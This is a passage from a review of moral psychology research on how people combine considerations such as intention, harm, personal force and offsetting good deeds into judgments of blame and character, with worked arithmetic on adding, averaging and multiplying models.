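If people added, the two columns of effects would be the same. If they averaged with fixed weights, the drop in each thought's effect would equal the other thought's share of the total weight. For Heinz, the effect of the risk to law and order dropped by 29%, so the risk to himself had a share of 0.29. By the same reasoning, the risk to law and order had a share of 0.52, which leaves roughly 0.18 for the initial impression. The shares for Paul, in the same order, are 0.24, 0.54 and 0.23. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the two stories agree so well or that the remainder is positive, though the same people judged both thieves.

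The lines were not quite parallel, however. In both stories, the line for medium personal risk was flatter than the lines for low and high personal risk, and the interaction was significant. Hommers and colleagues attribute this to unequal weights and suggest that a medium risk to law and order had less weight than an extreme one. But under the averaging formula, the flatter line seems to mean that the risk to law and order had a smaller share of the weight when personal risk was medium, so medium personal risk must have had more weight than low or high personal risk. It isn't obvious why a medium risk should count for more than an extreme one. Averaging can fit many patterns that nobody predicted if a theorist can choose a separate weight for every level of every consideration.

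The strongest recent claim for plain averaging concerns how people judge character rather than acts. Landy and Perry (2024), in *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, report five studies with 720 participants, including undergraduates, online workers and community members. Across five measures of importance, participants cared most about whether somebody was honest, helpful, compassionate, loyal and responsible. They seemed to combine what they knew about a person by taking a simple average.

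*How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, the researchers' summary for the Cognitive Science Society, gives the example of Sam, a colleague who always tells the truth, even when it is cruel. Participants mostly considered a person more moral the more often that person showed a moral trait, even at extreme levels, contrary to Aristotle's suggestion that a person can have too much of a good trait. So Sam's extreme honesty counts fully in Sam's favor, but a lack of compassion brings the average down.

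If everyone is told the same number of traits, a linear effect of each trait is as consistent with adding as with averaging. Distinguishing the two rules requires varying the number of traits. Landy has also modified the claim that the averages are unweighted. In *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, Landy and Adriazola (2026) propose that people average all the available information but give negative information more weight, though they describe the research behind this proposal as limited.

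### Pairs of misdeeds

Some of the best evidence for the old idea that bad information weighs more comes from an experiment with results that counted against both adding and simple averaging. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, how wrong it would be to do both of two things, such as pocketing the tip that another customer had left for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's dog because it barked.

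A separate group of 81 students had rated 16 such misdeeds one at a time. Birnbaum scored the answers so that lower numbers are worse. Keeping a dime from a telephone booth got 8.79, pocketing the tip 4.85, spreading sexual rumors about an acquaintance 3.27, and poisoning the dog 1.95. In the first experiment, 100 students rated 25 pairs, which combined each of five misdeeds with each of five others. In the second, 38 students rated 64 pairs twice.

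Birnbaum then predicted the rating of each pair from a weighted sum of the two single ratings, a form that includes both adding and averaging with fixed weights. The predictions correlated with the ratings at .94 in the first experiment and .95 in the second. However, almost any rule by which each misdeed makes the pair look worse would produce correlations nearly as high.

The students' ratings did not fit a simple average. The severity of one misdeed affected the rating a great deal when the other was mild, but much less when the other was already very bad. This interaction was highly significant, and 85 of the 100 students showed it individually, so it did not come from mixing people who follow different rules. Students rated a pair that combined a mild misdeed with a serious one closer to the serious one than a simple average would be.

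Birnbaum checked whether the interaction arose only because students ran out of room on the scale. A student who has already given the worst possible rating to a man who poisoned a dog can't rate him any lower when he also spreads rumors. Birnbaum left out every pair that contained either of the two worst misdeeds in the design, and the interaction remained. In the second experiment, he changed the label at the bottom of the scale from "seriously wrong" to "extremely evil" to leave more room for grave misdeeds. Students used the lowest ratings less often, but the interaction had the same form.

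For the third check, Birnbaum looked at pairs in which the two misdeeds were about equally bad. A rule that pulls the rating toward the worse misdeed has little effect on these pairs, so they show how students translate an impression into a number. He used them to estimate a correction for the rating scale, which was nearly a straight line. The interaction remained after he applied the correction to all the pairs. This check assumes that the ratings of single misdeeds are correct and that averaging holds for closely matched pairs.

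### Two explanations of the pull toward the worse deed

Birnbaum's own proposal, the range model, adds a penalty for the distance between the two misdeeds. If both have equal weight, the impression of the pair is

$$J = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} + \omega\,\frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{s_1 + s_2},$$

where $\omega$ is a constant that Birnbaum estimated at −2.61 in one experiment and −2.32 in the other. Take a value of −2.5. Keeping the dime and poisoning the dog have an average of 5.37, and the penalty for their distance is about 1.6, so the pair gets 3.8. Pocketing the tip and playing on people's sympathies to get one's own way (5.78) have nearly the same average, 5.32. But these two are close together, so the penalty is only 0.2 and the pair gets 5.1. Simple averaging would give the two pairs almost the same rating. The range model more than halved the squared error that adding or simple averaging left.

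The rival explanation keeps the weighted average but gives worse misdeeds more weight. If the weight is 10 minus the rating, the dime has a weight of 1.21 and the dog 8.05, and their average falls from 5.37 to 2.8. The tip and the sympathies have weights of 5.15 and 4.22, so their average hardly changes. This explanation therefore predicts the same sort of interaction. Birnbaum suggests several reasons why bad deeds might weigh more, including that they call for action, such as punishment, and that they may be rarer and so reveal more about the person.

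When Birnbaum made the weight a straight-line function of badness, the rival model fitted the first experiment as well as the range model did. It fitted the second less well, and adding the range penalty to it improved the fit significantly. This gives the range model a slight advantage over only the simplest version of its rival, and a more flexible relation between badness and weight might have removed that advantage. Birnbaum thought the existing data could not sharply distinguish the two ideas. In 1971, Gregg Oden and Anderson had found that people's judgments of the badness of groups of criminals did not fit adding, and had explained the departure with unequal weights. According to Birnbaum, the departure was in the direction the range model predicts.

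Differences in how sure people are about each misdeed might explain both patterns. Birnbaum supposes that a misdeed suggests a range of possible values to a person. Pocketing a tip could be anything from absent-minded to mean, while poisoning a dog is hard to interpret favorably. A person asked about the pair looks for a value that suits both, and that value lies nearer to the misdeed with the narrower range. Ratings of the single misdeeds support this, since the worse ones had narrower ranges (the correlation between value and spread was .82). *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* cites research from the 1970s that found the same for words that describe personality.

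In one version of this idea, the weight of each misdeed is inversely proportional to its spread, $\sigma$:

$$J = \frac{s_1/\sigma_1 + s_2/\sigma_2}{1/\sigma_1 + 1/\sigma_2}.$$

On a second scale that Birnbaum calculated, the dog has a value of 0 and a spread of 1.00, and the dime has a value of 5.50 and a spread of 1.81. Simple averaging gives 2.75, and this formula gives about 1.96. Under this formula, bad deeds weigh more only because people are surer about them. A serious misdeed should therefore lose some of its extra weight when its details are in doubt, which an experimenter could test by making the story vaguer.

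Weights may also differ from person to person. In *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, Forsyth (1985) had people judge someone who kept or broke a common moral norm, with good or bad consequences. Averaging with unequal weights accounted for the judgments of two strongly idealistic groups: "absolutists", who also believe in universal moral rules, and "situationists", who do not. Keeping the norm counted for less when the consequences were extremely bad. It is also doubtful that a single kind of averaging covers both good and bad character. *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions* compared averaging models with models of rational belief change and found that judgments of good and bad character call for different models.

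The explanations differ on what determines the weight of a piece of information. As Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) describe the theories, some say the weight depends on the information's own value, with extreme information weighing more, or on its rarity. In the later form of the range model, the weight depends on rank, meaning whether the item is the better or the worse one in its set. *Multiattribute Judgment* (2021), which concerns decisions about a vaccine and not moral judgments, found that neither adding nor averaging with constant weights fitted the data, and that weights that depend on the combination of information did better.

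If weights depend on value, a researcher could measure the weight for pocketing a tip once and use it for every pair that includes the tip. If they depend on rank, the tip gets the larger weight when paired with the dime and the smaller one when paired with the dog, so no fixed list of weights for single misdeeds would predict how people judge them together.

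## The view that considerations multiply or switch each other off

Someone who averages fault and harm with fixed weights still counts the damage against a person who did nothing wrong, and many people find that implausible. If a man knocks over coffee because a colleague fainted against him, he seems to deserve no blame, whether the spill smudged a page or ruined a laptop. Harm seems to add to blame only in proportion to how much the person is at fault.

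Criminal law often combines considerations this way. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who skid on an icy road in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a young girl and faces 2.5 to 15 years in prison. A sober, careful driver who skidded in either place would normally face no criminal penalty. Multiplying the considerations, unlike adding them, can explain why the outcome matters so much for a drunk driver and not at all for a careful one.

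Psychologists working on attribution theory went further and argued that people blame someone only if that person both caused a harm and meant to cause it. This implies that people don't blame someone who tries to cause harm and fails, just as a product is zero if either factor is zero.

### Scaling, switching off and reversal

Intention could change the effect of harm in several ways. In this invented example, the numbers are the extra points of blame for ruining the laptop instead of the notes:

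| Pattern | After an accident | After a deliberate act | Average effect | Interaction | Interaction ÷ average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Switching off | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Reversal | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With scaling, harm always counts, but it counts for more when the act is deliberate. With switching off, accidental harm doesn't count at all. With reversal, the effect changes direction, as it does in the example of the expensive present and may do in self-defense. All three patterns have an interaction of 4 points, so reporting only that the interaction is significant doesn't show which one occurred. In the last column, a ratio between 0 and 2 means scaling, 2 means switching off, and more than 2 means reversal.

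Researchers have to calculate the ratio separately for each consideration, because the same interaction can switch off a weak consideration and barely affect a strong one. If intention has an average effect of 20 points, an interaction of 4 points only makes that effect vary between 18 and 22.

Many researchers report the share of variance that each effect explains, which can be misleading. Suppose people give 9 points of blame for a deliberate large harm and none in the other three cases. Each consideration can switch off the other here, yet intention alone explains a third of the variance, harm alone explains another third, and the interaction explains only the remaining third. Large separate effects are therefore evidence against switching off only if the interaction is much smaller.

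### Burned hands and failed attempts

Cushman tested attribution theory with 1,120 visitors to a website. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Cushman varied whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants this, and whether the hand is burned. The study used all eight combinations in eight different settings, and asked separate groups of 160 people about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment.

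In a later experiment, the partner always suffered a burn, but in half the stories the cause was a different piece of hot metal. The table gives the share of variance, in percent, that each consideration explained:

| Judgment | What varied besides belief and desire | Belief | Desire | Outcome or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Whether a burn occurred | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Permissibility | Whether a burn occurred | 63 | 21 | 3 |
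| Blame | Whether a burn occurred | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| Punishment | Whether a burn occurred | 38 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrongness | Whether Jenny caused the burn | 64 | 18 | 6 |
| Blame | Whether Jenny caused the burn | 25 | 3 | 56 |
| Punishment | Whether Jenny caused the burn | 36 | 10 | 36 |

When the stories varied whether a burn occurred, the considerations combined almost additively. For blame, two interactions were significant, but each explained less than 0.1% of the variance. For punishment, none was significant. People blamed Jenny for trying and failing to burn her partner, and they blamed her slightly for a burn she neither wanted nor expected. Cushman had not expected this. With only eight settings to average over, the tests could have missed a small interaction. But interactions and error together accounted for no more than 15% of the variance, so any switching off would have to be small.

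Other studies also count against multiplying. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite several in which the outcome still affected adults' judgments, including some where nobody had intended harm. Lane and Anderson found parallel lines for gratitude.

However, the agent in these "accident" stories may still be at fault. A person who welds metal that someone else is holding should perhaps have thought about the heat. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, notes that people blame negligence but usually forgive harm beyond a person's control, such as hitting somebody during a seizure. The slight blame for Jenny's accident may therefore be blame for carelessness. If so, lack of control might switch off the effect of harm even though lack of intention does not. The story of the man whose colleague fainted would test this better than the welding story.

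### When something else does the harm

When the stories varied whether Jenny or something else caused the burn, her belief and her causal role clearly interacted, and the interaction explained 5% of the variance in both blame and punishment. Since shares of variance grow with the square of an effect, the figures imply that her belief made about 2.6 times as much difference to blame when she caused the burn as when she did not. Her causal role made about 1.9 times as much difference when she expected the burn as when she did not. For punishment, both ratios are about 2.2. Each consideration therefore scaled the other's effect but did not switch it off.

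However, some people may let one consideration switch off another, even if the averages don't show it. In a further experiment, Cushman described a runner, Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, falsely believing they will kill him. In one version, nothing happens. In the other, the rival dies because the salad happened to contain hazelnuts. Brown's plan and actions are the same in both, but people were more likely to give him no prison sentence if the rival died. With 200 people per version, 34.5% gave no sentence when the rival died and 19.5% when he lived. In a repeat with 100 per version, the figures were 45% and 16%. Among people who did give a sentence, its length did not differ significantly between versions.

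If the sentences really were the same length, the average in the repeat would fall by about a third because some people went from a full sentence to none, even though nobody scaled their sentence down. Only individual answers can distinguish this from a group in which everybody reduces the sentence by a third.

Cushman explains the result with two competing processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and examine the agent's state of mind. When the hazelnuts kill the rival, people trace the death to the nuts, which can keep them from considering Brown's malice. When nobody dies, there is no cause to look for, so they judge Brown by his malice. A death can therefore raise the punishment if the poisoner caused it and lower it if something else did, which is a reversal. An additivist can again redescribe the case by treating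 "a death he caused" and "a death he did not cause" as different considerations.

The evidence for this all-or-nothing pattern comes from a single pair of stories. As printed, the version with the death mistakenly says that Brown, not the rival, was allergic to hazelnuts. If participants read that text, confusion might explain some of the acquittals.

### What people are asked to judge

Outcomes have so little effect on judgments of wrongness and permissibility that scaling the effect by Jenny's state of mind would hardly change it, which partly explains why these judgments look additive. When the stories varied who caused the burn, belief and cause interacted for blame and punishment but not for wrongness.

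Judgments of character depend on yet another mix of considerations. According to Cushman's 2015 review, a desire alone is enough for people to judge someone's character negatively. They think badly of someone who has wished for years that an elderly neighbor would have a heart attack, even though he has done nothing wrong or punishable. Malice counts in full here, although there is no action or harm to multiply it by.

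Depending on the kind of wrong, a lack of intent can also nearly remove an act's wrongness in people's judgment or leave much of it. People tend to judge that someone who accidentally serves a guest a dangerous allergen has not acted wrongly, but that someone who unknowingly sleeps with a long-lost sister has.

People judge an agent's state of mind partly by the outcome, which Kupfer et al. call "backwards inference". A bad outcome could therefore add blame both directly and by making the agent's state of mind seem worse. If a story includes little about that state of mind, an experimenter could mistake the indirect effect for a change in how people combine state of mind and outcome. Cushman's stories reduce this problem by stating what Jenny believed and wanted.

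### Pushing somebody off a bridge

The best-known interaction in moral psychology comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, but most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The cases differ in at least two ways. The man's death is a means of saving the others, while the death on the track is a side effect. Pushing him also takes personal force, which *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines as force that strikes the victim and comes from the killer's own muscles.

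Greene and colleagues first separated personal force from touch and distance. Participants found pushing the man with a pole about as unacceptable as pushing him by hand, but found dropping him through a trapdoor more acceptable. The distance between him and the person operating the trapdoor made no significant difference.

They then gave each of 366 people one of four dilemmas. In two of these, Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop of track where one man is standing, and either the man's body or a heavy weight behind him stops the trolley. In the other two, Joe crosses a narrow bridge to reach a switch and either pushes a man out of the way or runs into him. In both cases the man falls to his death. People rated the deliberate push less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which did not differ significantly from one another. Force and intention seemed to make an act less acceptable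 only when they occurred together.

Greene and colleagues also reanalyzed older ratings of 19 dilemmas, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory):

| | Death as a side effect | Death as a means | Effect of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 | −0.67 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 | −1.61 |
| Effect of force | +0.28 | −0.66 | |

The interaction is 0.94 points, about five times force's average effect of −0.19. That ratio alone would indicate a reversal, but the rise of 0.28 was not significant, so the figures are also compatible with switching off. For intention, the interaction is only 0.8 times the average effect, so force changes the size of intention's effect without removing or reversing it. In these older ratings, unlike in the four new dilemmas, intention mattered even without force.

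Partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size, is .02 for the interaction in the four dilemmas and .26 in the reanalysis. These values can't be compared directly, because the measure compares an effect with the unexplained variation, and the reanalysis averaged many people's ratings of each dilemma, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. It is safer to compare the sizes of the interactions in points on the rating scale, as long as the scales are similar.

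### Replications around the world

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The study required a Bayes factor above 10 as evidence of an effect, meaning that the data had to be more than 10 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not. In all three groups of countries (Western, Southern and Eastern), people judged killing someone for the greater good less acceptable when it involved personal force.

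The interaction was less consistent. These are its sizes on a nine-point scale, where a positive number means that force lowered acceptability more when the death was intended:

| Countries | Trolley, strict exclusions | Trolley, people familiar with such dilemmas included | Speedboat, strict exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Southern | 1.00 | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| Eastern | −0.11 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

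The speedboat dilemma has the same structure, but somebody has to throw a passenger overboard to save five swimmers. In Western countries, the evidence was strong for both dilemmas, and the trolley effect (partial eta squared = .019) closely matched the original. In Southern countries, the evidence was strong only for the trolley, and only with the familiar participants included. In Eastern countries, all results were inconclusive.

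The inconclusive results do not show that people in Eastern countries add moral considerations. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per group in this part of the study, but after strict exclusions they had only 323 in the Eastern group and 690 in the Southern one. When they excluded nobody, the Eastern group also showed strong evidence of the interaction for the trolley. The weaker results for the speedboat are harder to attribute to small samples, because the interaction was half as large in the West too, where the sample was large. If people combined force and intention by one general rule, changing the setting from a railway to a boat should not have made that difference.

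Intention also does not always need personal force to have a large effect. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) used stories in which a bystander only waves or beckons, and a man who sees this steps in front of the trolley and dies. In some versions his body stops the trolley, so his death is the means of saving five workers. In others the workers also see the gesture and get off the track, so his death is a side effect. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), people rated waving 3.20 and beckoning 3.24 when the death was a means, and 4.95 and 5.09 when it was a side effect. Intention therefore lowered ratings by about 1.8 points without any personal force, and its interaction with the type of gesture was only 0.1 points.

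This conflicts with the result from Greene and colleagues' four dilemmas, though not with their reanalysis. An earlier meta-analysis that McHugh and colleagues cite found that using a death as a means had a small overall effect, which varied with personal force. The conflict may arise partly because it is hard to say what somebody intends. Joe has to push the man on the bridge to reach the switch, but the man's death does not help him, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that his plan does not strictly require it.

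### The loyal husband and the hijacked plane

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested the idea that people evaluate the agent, the deed and the consequences separately and then combine the three. In their main story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. He has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies. Two weeks later, either he is ill and his wife has symptoms, or it was a false alarm. People rated how acceptable his conduct was from 1 to 10.

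In one experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of this story. Honesty raised ratings by 4.4 points on average, loyalty by 1.9 and the good outcome by 0.5. Loyalty and honesty each had a larger effect when the other was present, with an interaction of 1.2 points. In a second experiment, 786 people each rated only one version, and the interaction was nearly twice as large, at 2.3 points, slightly more than loyalty's average effect of 2.05.

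Dubljević and colleagues' models show how many points loyalty was worth in each situation:

| Rest of the story | People who rated all eight versions | People who rated one version |
|---|---|---|
| He lies, and they are ill | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| He lies, false alarm | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| He tells the truth, and they are ill | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| He tells the truth, false alarm | 2.6 | 2.8 |

People who saw only one version gave the husband no credit for his loyalty if he lied and his wife fell ill. The rating scale could explain this apparent switching off, because an unfaithful liar with a sick wife already averaged only 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, which left little room to rate him lower than a loyal one. People who saw all eight versions gave loyalty some credit in every case. Comparing the versions may have encouraged them to treat each fact as a separate item, or they may have spread out their ratings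 to make room for all eight.

The second experiment also had a story about a hijacked plane. A martial arts instructor wants either to protect the passengers or to keep some stolen jewels, and either calms the hijacker or cripples him. Everyone else on board then either dies or survives. Calming the hijacker raised the average rating by about 2 points if the others died but only about 1 if they survived. The good deed and the good outcome together therefore added less than the sum of their separate effects, whereas loyalty and honesty together had added more. Simply multiplying good qualities can't produce both results. The scale may again be partly responsible, since the best version averaged 9.2 out of 10.

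Interactions also appear in dilemmas other than these two stories. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) presents 46 sacrificial dilemmas that vary personal force, intention, who benefits, and whether the victim would have died anyway. Each of these factors affected people's judgments, and so did interactions between the factors.

### Probabilities and numbers of lives

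Multiplication is easiest to justify when an outcome is uncertain. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving ten people saves five on average, and if it has no chance of success, the number of people in danger makes no difference. Someone who added a fixed bonus for the size of the group would give credit for a hopeless rescue.

In a 2010 study, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene had people in a brain scanner judge whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save a group. They varied the size of the group and its probability of dying without help. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the expected number of lives, which is the product of the two. This is evidence that the brain represents something like the product, but it does not establish how closely people's ratings follow it.

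Cohen and Ahn (2016) proposed that people choose between the sides of a dilemma by comparing the personal value they place on each, including the value of a group as a whole. Cohen, Cromley and Freda developed the theory further in *Psychological value theory* (2021) and found that the value people saw in human lives depended heavily on who the people were but very little on how many were in the group. If each life has a fixed value, multiplying that value by the number of people makes five strangers worth five times as much as one, and so does adding up the strangers one by one. The finding therefore counts against both rules under that assumption.

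### How large the interactions are

The table compares the sizes of the interactions in these experiments, ignoring their signs, by dividing each one by the average effect of each consideration involved. The figures for Cushman's experiments come from the shares of variance.

| Experiment | Considerations | Ratio for the weaker one | Ratio for the stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues, 19 dilemmas | Force and intention | 4.9 | 0.8 |
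| Dubljević and colleagues, one version each | Loyalty and honesty | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cushman, blame | Belief and cause | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cushman, punishment | Belief and cause | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, all eight versions | Loyalty and honesty | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, hijacked plane | Deed and outcome | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cushman, blame | Desire and outcome | under 0.2 | under 0.2 |

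Personal force is the only consideration with an interaction clearly larger than its separate effect. Its average effect is small, but it makes an intended killing considerably less acceptable. Loyalty comes next, with an interaction about as large as its average effect when people see one version of the story. Leaving out that interaction would give a liar too much credit for his loyalty and an honest man too little.

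In the middle rows, the interaction changes the size of the effects but not their direction. The change can still be substantial. With a ratio of 0.7, a consideration counts about twice as much in one setting as in the other. The ratio is 0.3 for the stronger consideration in the syphilis and hijacking stories, so it counts only about a third more in one setting than in the other.

Cushman found no significant interaction between Jenny's state of mind and the outcome in judgments of wrongness or punishment, and only negligible interactions in judgments of blame. This counts against the view that considerations multiply, because its most intuitive example is that intention changes how much a harm matters.

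## The view that some wrongs cannot be offset

Many people believe some wrongs are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them. This conflicts with simply adding moral considerations, which would let a murderer restore his standing by saving enough strangers. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is wrong to knowingly punish somebody for a crime he did not commit, however much good it would do. Psychologists call a rule non-compensatory if a good value on one consideration can't always make up for a bad value on another.

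Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, use carbon offsets as an example. A return flight between New York and Los Angeles emits about 1.3 tons of carbon dioxide, and a passenger can pay about 13 dollars for seven trees that will absorb the same amount. If moral considerations simply add up, the flight and the trees cancel out. Critics reply that the passenger is only buying a clean conscience, and a parody website offered to offset adultery by paying somebody else to be faithful. This offset is absurd partly because it does nothing for the person who was wronged. Character is another reason to doubt that good deeds cancel bad ones, since a man who was capable of poisoning a dog may still be capable of it after a hundred shifts at an animal shelter.

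### One bad deed and many good ones

After the experiments with pairs of misdeeds, Birnbaum published *Morality judgment* (1973) and, with D. R. Riskey, *Compensatory effects in moral judgment* (1974), subtitled "Two rights don't make up for a wrong". According to Johnson and Ahn, these papers show that someone who has done something extremely bad needs many good deeds to restore their reputation, if they can restore it at all.

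It matters a great deal whether recovery is slow or impossible. Suppose a bad deed is worth −8, a good deed is worth 2, and 0 is neutral:

| Rule | No good deeds | 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | −8 | −6 | 0 | 32 | 192 |
| Averaging, equal weights | −8 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Averaging, bad deed has 5 times the weight | −8 | −6.3 | −3.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adding, each good deed worth half the one before | −8 | −6 | −4.3 | −4 | −4 |

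Giving the bad deed more weight delays the recovery but doesn't prevent it. The judgment levels off below neutral only in the last row, where no number of good deeds is enough. That row is still a sum, in which the good deeds together contribute an amount that depends only on how many there are and never exceeds 4. So somebody can believe that nothing makes up for a terrible wrong and still combine moral considerations by adding them.

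To test whether such a person adds, an experimenter would have to describe the same good deeds done by a man who has done nothing wrong. Under the capped sum, twenty shifts at the shelter raise his standing by 4 points, the same as for the poisoner. *Moral contamination* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that the two would gain equally. In its experiments, someone's moral history affected how people judged that person's good deeds but not the bad ones. If the poisoner gets less credit for each shift than a blameless man would, the good and bad deeds interact.

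Other research supports the idea that people's opinion of someone recovers slowly after a wrong, but doesn't settle whether it ever recovers fully. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) conclude in a review that learning something bad about a new acquaintance generally affects people's impression more than learning something good. They also report that people judge how good someone is overall mostly by the worst thing that person has done. In experiments described in Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found that people need more evidence to conclude that someone's character has improved than to conclude that it has declined. These findings fit equally well whether people give bad deeds heavy weight or limit how much good deeds can count.

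### Repairing the harm

Johnson and Ahn ran nine online studies in the United States on how people judge someone who does both harm and good. The first four used ten short stories. In one, the main character drops two pounds of litter and then volunteers to pick up about two pounds. Participants rated how much blame or praise the character deserved overall, from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised).

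The table gives the difference between each pair of versions in standard deviations, to account for variation among participants. The last three figures can be calculated from the test statistics that Johnson and Ahn report.

| Less blame | More blame | Participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and equal repair | Harm alone | 82 | 1.07 |
| Harm and double repair | Harm and equal repair | 82 | 0.25 |
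| Harm first, good deed second | Good deed first, harm second | 87 | 0.60 |
| Good deed repairs the harm directly | Good deed is of a similar kind | 137 | 0.19 |
| Good deed is of a similar kind | Good deed is unrelated | 137 | 0.11 (not significant) |

Repair reduced blame a great deal but did not remove it. Somebody who had picked up as much litter as they had dropped still received an average rating about two thirds of a standard deviation below neutral. Across the ten stories this result was only marginally significant, so it may hold for some kinds of harm but not others. Partial offsetting is also consistent with adding. If dropping the litter is worth −3 and picking up the same amount is worth +2, the sum is −1.

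That explanation predicts that picking up four pounds would bring the total to 1, which is mild praise. In the second study, however, doubling the good deed made little difference, and the average rating was still slightly below neutral, though not significantly so. The comparison between the first two rows of the table is rough because it involves different participants. But participants in the second study also rated the person's character before and after learning of the repair, and the pattern was the same. An equal repair improved the rating by about 1.3 standard deviations and doubling it added only about 0.3, which the capped sum can explain but a plain sum cannot.

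The amount of good may count for more when people compare two cases directly. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu asked 210 Americans to compare two people who had given 410 and 520 cans of food to a food bank, or had stolen those numbers from a grocery store, along with two similar pairs. On a scale from 1 (equally praiseworthy or blameworthy) to 7 (one much more so than the other), the average rating was 3.33 for the donors and 2.65 for the thieves, so the amount of good made more difference than the amount of harm. Johnson and Ahn's participants saw only one version of each story, though they were told when the repair was double the harm. Tan and colleagues' donors also had no wrong to make up for. Perhaps people give extra credit for extra generosity but see little merit in repairing more damage than one did.

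### The same deeds in a different order

Johnson and Ahn's third study raises a more basic problem for adding. Participants blamed people more for doing a good deed and then a harm than for doing the same two things in the opposite order. But the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum:

$$-3 + 2 = 2 + (-3) = -1.$$

Any rule that takes an unordered list of deeds must give both stories the same judgment, however many deeds there are and whatever values people give them. A capped sum doesn't help, because it depends only on how many good deeds there are. Averages and products with fixed weights fail too.

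An additivist can weight each deed by its position in a sequence. If a harm is worth −3, a good deed is worth 2, and the second deed counts double, then a harm followed by a good deed totals −3 + 4 = 1, while a good deed followed by a harm totals 2 − 6 = −4. The total is still a sum, but it depends on the order of the deeds. Giving later deeds more weight is consistent with research cited by Johnson and Ahn, in which people judging a whole life gave far more weight to what somebody did near its end.

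Another possibility is that participants responded to motive. In one version of a story, Riley uses five pounds of plastic and the next week gives 9 dollars to an ocean charity to offset it. In the other, Riley gives the money first and then uses the plastic because the donation has already offset it. Riley seems sorry in the first version but seems to feel entitled to pollute in the second, so someone who added up motives as well as deeds would judge the two differently. Johnson and Ahn acknowledge that they can't tell whether the latest deed counts for more or whether the motive behind it matters. Participants also learned of the deeds in the order they happened, so the effect might come from hearing about the harm last. A story told in flashback, with no motives given, would help separate these explanations.

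Order may also change which good deeds help. In the fourth study, Riley made up for the plastic by paying to clean plastic out of the ocean, by paying to clean up oil spills, or by volunteering on election day. Direct repair reduced blame most, but participants may simply have thought that it did more good. Johnson and Ahn had a separate group check that the similar and unrelated good deeds seemed equally good, but did not have the group rate the direct repairs. Blame did not differ significantly between the similar and unrelated deeds. Hommers and Anderson's stamp collector also made a direct repair, which may be part of why replacing the stamps reduced his punishment so much.

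Similarity between the good deed and the harm seems to have the opposite effect when the good deed comes first. Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting People Off the Hook*, found that a man's campaign against teenage drug use made people more willing to excuse his later sexual harassment, but a campaign against sexual harassment did not, because it made him look like a hypocrite. If a single experiment confirmed that similarity helps when the good deed follows the harm but hurts when it precedes it, the result would be a crossover, which no sum of separate contributions from the deeds, their order and their similarity could produce.

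Johnson and Ahn explain these patterns by arguing that people treat deeds as evidence of character and blame the person accordingly. Their later studies support this. Among 324 people who judged buyers of carbon offsets, ratings of the buyer's character predicted blame about seven times as strongly as the belief that polluting breaks a moral rule. In another study, participants read about someone who had either volunteered at a homeless shelter or repeatedly cheated on a partner, and who then caused harm and repaired it. They blamed the cheater about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the volunteer. Remorse reduced blame slightly, and it made no difference whether the person felt private guilt or public shame.

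The participants also blamed the cheat more before they learned of any repair. This conflicts with the finding in *Moral contamination* that a person's history does not affect how people see a bad deed. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions, since someone can think two acts are equally bad and still blame one person more than the other.

If people use deeds as evidence, the meaning of each deed can depend on the others, so we have no reason to expect people to add them up. But we can learn little from the studies about wrongs that nothing can offset. Some of the stories involved fraud or racial discrimination, but others involved flights, litter and plastic bags, and how people judge those is a poor guide to how they think about murder.

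### Thresholds in choosing who gets a kidney

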